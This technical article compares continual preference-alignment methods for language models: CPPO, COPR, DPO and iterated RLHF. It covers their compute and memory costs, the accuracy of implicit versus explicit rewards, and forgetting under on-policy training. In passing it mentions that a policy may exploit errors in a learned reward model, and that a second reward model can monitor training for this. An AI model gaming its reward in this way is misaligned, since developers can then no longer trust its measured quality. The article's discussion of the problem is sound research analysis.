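Developers can reduce both totals. In the forum experiments for *CPPO*, Zhang and colleagues trained only the top 8 layers of a 7-billion-parameter policy, on four GPUs with 80 GB each. With COPR or DPO, a developer can also compute the previous policy's probabilities in advance and then unload that policy, which leaves one model in memory.

CPPO needs no old rankings, but protecting its reward model from forgetting also takes memory. Penalizing changes to a parameter requires storing its old value and its importance weight. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, these take up about 28 GB at 2 bytes each. A 5% sample of the first task in the COPR benchmark is only a few megabytes of text, so the reason to avoid storing old examples is privacy or lack of access.

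### How retraining adds up

A developer who retrains on the data from every task so far processes the first task's data again at each later stage. The table lists the number of training examples for the COPR benchmark, assuming one pass through the data at each stage.

| Stage | New examples | All old and new examples | New examples and 5% of the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35,200 | 35,200 | 35,200 |
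| Summaries | 14,800 | 50,000 | 16,560 |
| Reviews | 24,900 | 74,900 | 27,400 |
| Total | 74,900 | 160,100 | 79,160 |

Retraining on everything takes about twice as many examples as training with replay. Task order also matters, because the earliest data gets repeated most often. If the smallest task came first and the largest last, the total for retraining would fall to 129,400 examples.

The gap widens with more tasks. For $T$ tasks of $n$ examples each, retraining on everything processes

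$$n + 2n + \dots + Tn = \frac{nT(T+1)}{2}$$

examples, which grows with roughly the square of the number of tasks. If the developer instead replays a fraction $f$ of the old data, the total is

$$nT + f\,\frac{nT(T-1)}{2}.$$

Training on ten tasks takes $55n$ examples with full retraining and $12.25n$ with 5% replay. A hundred tasks take $5{,}050n$ and about $348n$, respectively. The replay total also has a squared term, because the store grows with every task. At 5%, the store is as large as one task's dataset when the 21st task arrives. A store of fixed size, like LifeAlign's, avoids this growth but holds fewer examples of each old task or drops the oldest.

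None of this depends on whether there is a reward model. Running DPO on all the old and new data at every stage would take 160,100 examples and no reward model, while CPPO could train its reward model on the same three tasks with 74,900 examples. A reward model does add a second round of training at each stage, so iterated RLHF would first fit the reward model to the 160,100 examples and then train the policy on their prompts.

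The forum benchmark gives almost the same ratio. Zhang and colleagues list 348,718 training examples for the 18 forums, and retraining on everything over the three stages would take about 708,000. They say iterated RLHF needs more memory because it retrains both models from scratch for each task. Retraining should need more time and disk space, but it keeps the same models in memory as ordinary PPO.

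### Is COPR cheaper than CPPO?

CPPO's average on the forum benchmark was 0.013 higher than COPR's, a difference well within the variation between runs. In *COPR*, Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is better once training resources are also considered, because it doesn't train a separate reward model. Preferring COPR for this reason is reasonable when the scores are so close, but they report no measurements of time, memory or computation for either method, so the size of the saving is unclear. They also don't account for COPR's need for stored examples, which CPPO's original design doesn't use.

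The CPPO paper reports timings only to show that its learned weights add little to PPO's running time. Its generation times are more relevant here, because DPO and COPR skip that step. Generating a batch of 512 summaries took about 400 seconds with the smallest GPT-2 policy and 1,600 seconds with the 1.3-billion-parameter version. The published settings imply about 100 batches per task, or 51,200 summaries. At these speeds, generating them would take about 11 hours with the small policy and 44 hours with the larger one. The measurements come from two older GPUs with 32 GB of memory each, and current software generates text much faster, so they are a poor guide to running times today. But they show that generation can take up much of PPO's running time.

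Training the reward model took a lot of computation in this experiment too. For the first task, it took five passes through 52,243 comparisons of two summaries each, or about 522,000 summaries in total. The policy's updates covered about 205,000 summaries, and the policy was roughly a tenth of the reward model's size. If computation grows in proportion to both model size and the amount of text, training the reward model took more than 20 times as much computation as updating the policy. It would have taken only about half as much as updating the policy if the two models had been the same size and the reward model had made a single pass through the comparisons. The computation saved by leaving out the reward model therefore depends heavily on its size and how long it trains.

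### Scoring responses that nobody has ranked

A reward model can turn a limited number of human rankings into scores for any amount of text. CPPO's reward model scored the roughly 51,200 summaries that the policy wrote during the first task. Without it, people would have had to judge almost as many summaries as there were comparisons in the original dataset.

After policy training, developers can also use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, filter data for a later model or notice when response quality drops. To limit overoptimization, Zhang and colleagues suggest training an additional reward model to check the policy during training, and stopping early when quality no longer improves. A developer who trains with DPO or COPR may need a scorer for such checks anyway.

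The optional scoring module in *COPF* restores some of these uses. Average accuracy was 0.902 when the module, rather than people, ranked the responses for the second group of forums, and 0.897 when people ranked all the responses. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, and the difference is too small to show that automatic rankings are better. But the second group contains nearly half the training examples in CPPO's version of the benchmark, so a scorer could greatly reduce the number of human labels needed when tasks are similar.

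A policy trained with DPO can also score new responses, through its implicit reward. In a sequence of tasks, the score depends on which earlier model serves as the reference. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_t$ the policy after task $t$, then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y \mid x)}.$$

Each term on the right is the change from one stage of training. Comparing the current model with the previous one captures only the latest change, while comparing it with the original captures every stage but also any damage that later stages did to earlier preferences. To score an old task reliably, the developer may have to keep a copy of the policy from just after training on that task.

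COPR's policy can rank responses in the same way, but the size of its implicit reward means little. If the policy matches its target for a preference pair, the implicit rewards of the two responses differ by $2r_x$, which depends only on COPR's random draw for that prompt.

### How accurate are implicit rewards?

Lin and colleagues (2024) and others found that implicit rewards tend to rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than ordinary ("explicit") reward models do. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training both from the same language models, with the same data and Bradley-Terry loss.

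The main experiment used six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each configuration. After training the models on UltraFeedback, the researchers measured how often each kind of reward ranked the preferred response higher.

| Test data | Result |
|---|---|
| New examples from UltraFeedback | Explicit rewards usually more accurate |
| UltraFeedback responses, paraphrased or translated | Explicit rewards usually more accurate |
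| Mathematics and code | Implicit rewards about as accurate, or more so |

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how training on one response affects the score of another. An explicit reward depends on the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, so raising the score of one answer also tends to raise the scores of answers with similar representations. An implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens. If people prefer the answer "Take the train" and training raises its probability, the probability of the equivalent answer "Go by rail" may stay the same or even fall.

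Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones without learning to write correct ones. This counts against another possible explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must both judge responses and write them. A model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without its total probability of writing a correct response growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta$, a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct response could learn to rank every correct response above every incorrect one and still write a correct response fewer than three times in a billion.

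They also tested this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is hard. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained with implicit rewards, could not write any valid routes itself, but it told valid routes from invalid ones on new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit version.

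What a developer loses by relying on implicit rewards in continual learning depends on what they want to score. If the subject changes, the results for mathematics and code suggest little or no loss. If the policy starts to phrase familiar answers differently, an explicit reward model should be more reliable. This matters for monitoring because a policy's wording often changes as it trains. However, Razin and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, so they did not measure how well either kind of reward holds up after training on later tasks. They measured how accurately the rewards rank responses, and a less accurate implicit reward doesn't necessarily mean the policy writes worse answers.

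The explicit rewards' advantage doesn't require a second network. The two kinds of reward in this study differ only in how they compute the score, and the layer that computes an explicit reward adds only about 4,000 parameters to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The scoring module in *COPF* is a layer of this kind, so it might rank rephrased answers better than the policy's implicit reward while adding very few parameters. However, it shares its network with the policy, whereas Razin and colleagues trained their explicit reward models separately.

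### Does training on the model's own responses reduce forgetting?

A reward model also makes it practical to train the policy on responses it has just written (on-policy training). PPO works this way, whereas DPO and COPR usually learn from a fixed set of responses written by people or other models.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that on-policy reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. In each case they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For the language models, they tested general abilities such as following instructions, answering factual questions and writing code. When the two methods performed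 equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left these abilities almost unchanged, but imitation weakened them, most of all after training on mathematics.

They looked for a measure that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where the prompts $x$ come from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model after it. A curve based on this distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

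This partly answers the concern that the KL penalty misses drift on old prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that drift on new prompts is still a useful warning sign, and a developer can measure it without old data or a reward model. But the pattern is statistical and leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. Their measure also averages over the old model's responses, while the usual penalty averages over the new policy's responses.

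To test whether the distance itself matters, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller problem. They trained a simple network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further to classify digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit, so the task had many solutions. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to what the network already did. Imitation moved the network towards whichever correct answers the researchers had chosen as labels, even if these were far from its usual answers.

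The researchers then calculated the set of correct labels closest to the network's original behavior. Imitating these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same result as reinforcement learning itself. The choice of responses therefore seems to be what protects old abilities, and those responses need not come from reinforcement learning.

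### How far this applies to preferences

The comparison with imitation doesn't settle whether DPO forgets more than PPO. Imitation learns only from good responses, while DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses relative to preferred ones. This difference matters because researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai and colleagues attributed it to learning from bad examples, an advantage that DPO might share. But when Shenfeld and colleagues compared on-policy and fixed-data methods, with and without bad examples, the on-policy methods retained more. If they are right, DPO on fixed responses lacks the main protection against forgetting. Thede and colleagues found that it still forgets much less than imitation, so the gap between PPO and DPO may be much smaller than the gap Shenfeld and colleagues measured between reinforcement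 learning and imitation.

Their reward was also more reliable than a learned one because it recorded whether the model had succeeded. A reward model for preferences can be wrong in ways that the policy learns to exploit, and a policy trained against one may move far from its starting point and forget more as a result. The researchers also tested general abilities after a single new task, and a model could keep those but lose a preference it had learned recently.

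The forum experiments offer a rough check with actual preferences. *CPPO* reports a backward transfer of −0.017 for plain PPO, and *COPR* reports −0.021 for DPO with replay of 5% of the old data. PPO's result varied by 0.035 between runs, and only DPO used replay, so these figures neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for on-policy training.

A developer can also train DPO on the policy's own responses, as long as someone or something ranks them. People could rank a small number of responses, but for tens of thousands the developer would probably want a reward model or another automatic judge. The results with well-chosen labels suggest the cheaper option of selecting existing preference pairs whose preferred response already has a fairly high probability under the current policy. This might reduce forgetting, but it would also leave out the pairs that teach the policy to respond very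 differently.

### Which arrangement suits which conditions

Iterated RLHF makes the most sense when the developer can keep all the old data and updates are infrequent. Outdated preferences are also easier to revise, because the developer can delete or relabel old rankings before retraining. With frequent updates, the growing dataset becomes the main problem. If the rankings are fixed and nobody needs a separate model to score responses, running DPO on all the data keeps these advantages without reinforcement learning.

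CPPO suits a developer who can't keep old rankings but wants to score new responses. The tasks should be similar, because a single reward model must learn them all in turn. If they differ greatly, a new reward model for each task is safer, provided the developer knows which task each prompt belongs to. Each reward model can then stay frozen, which prevents forgetting, but storage grows with every task, and scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

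DPO or COPR with replay is the better choice when computing power is limited, people have already ranked the responses, and the developer may keep a small sample of old data. DPO is simpler and needs no stored targets. COPR is worth the extra work if it retains preferences better on the developer's own tasks. The developer can check this by running both methods on the first two or three tasks. Plain sequential DPO, which stores no old data, needs the fewest resources. It is most suitable when later preferences overlap with earlier ones, as with instruction following and honesty in UltraFeedback.
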